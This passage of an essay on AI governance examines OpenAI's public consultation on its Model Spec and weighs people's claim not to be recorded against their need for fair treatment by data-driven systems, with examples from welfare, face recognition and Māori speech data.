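OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on grounds of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included guidance on political content. OpenAI says proposals were less likely to succeed the higher they went in its hierarchy of instructions, so the public had the least influence on the rules that users can't change.

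Some of this caution is reasonable. People judged single answers and weren't asked to consider, for example, whether a permissive rule would let someone run political persuasion on a huge scale. But OpenAI also focused on preferences shared across the crowd, so a small group with a distinctive objection was unlikely to change anything, even if its members took part in proportion to their numbers. The company didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their views.

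In Coyne's terms, this exercise provided evidence about preferences, while OpenAI kept the authority to decide. The company lists legitimacy among the exercise's limitations and doesn't call the exercise a vote. A simple way to go further would be for OpenAI to name a few contested defaults in advance, give a randomly chosen panel time and expert advice, and promise to adopt the panel's decision within published limits.

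Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that when OpenAI published the October 2026 Spec, it asked the public where they disagreed with the Spec's balance. Open comments can bring in objections that no survey designer thought of. But as with thumbs-up ratings, only people with the time and interest respond.

### The claim not to be recorded

People have a claim not to be recorded, and they may have good reasons to use it. A file can expose someone to an investigation, and having their face in a database makes them easier to find. When contractors scanned the faces of homeless people in Atlanta, those people became better represented in Google's data but gained no control over it.

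The two claims are often compatible. A secret ballot counts people's votes without recording how each person voted. A panel can set rules for face recognition, or ban it, without its members giving anyone images of their faces. Because Te Hiku Media kept control of its Māori recordings, the speakers had more say over the technology built from them than they would have had if the recordings had been a small part of a large company's data.

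Keeping personal data private conflicts with being treated well when a system needs information about someone, or about people like them, to treat them well. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions can't check how its fraud model treats ethnic groups unless enough claimants state their ethnicity, and many would rather not. A chatbot can't adapt its answers to someone's religion without knowing or guessing what it is. In medicine, one patient withholding a scan changes a model very little, but if most members of a small group withhold theirs, the model may become less reliable for the whole group, including those who were willing to share.

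Refusal also hides itself from the data. Imagine a group in which 40 percent of people object to being recorded. Three-quarters of the objectors opt out, and so do a tenth of the others. The share of objectors among those who remain is

$$\frac{0.4\times0.25}{0.4\times0.25+0.6\times0.9}\approx16\text{ percent}$$

A company that asked the people who stayed about recording would greatly underestimate opposition to it. Giving the group more weight wouldn't help, because those who stayed object to recording less than those who left. This is a strong reason to decide what may be recorded through a procedure that people can join without handing over their data, such as a public consultation or a vote in a legislature.

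Where the claims do conflict, it matters who gains from the record. If DWP wants ethnicity data only to look for discrimination, an independent body could hold the data and report totals, so that nobody who decides benefit claims sees a claimant's ethnicity data. Many claimants might accept that. A company that wants the same information to sell a more personal product has a weaker case, and a user who declines to provide it should still get a decent ordinary answer.

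The option to refuse to be recorded is worth little to people if refusing means losing something they need. An American who avoids credit bureaus may be unable to get a mortgage, and a Rotterdam welfare recipient couldn't refuse to have a file and still keep their benefits. People in that position have lost most of their claim not to be recorded, so they have a stronger claim to a say in what the records are used for.
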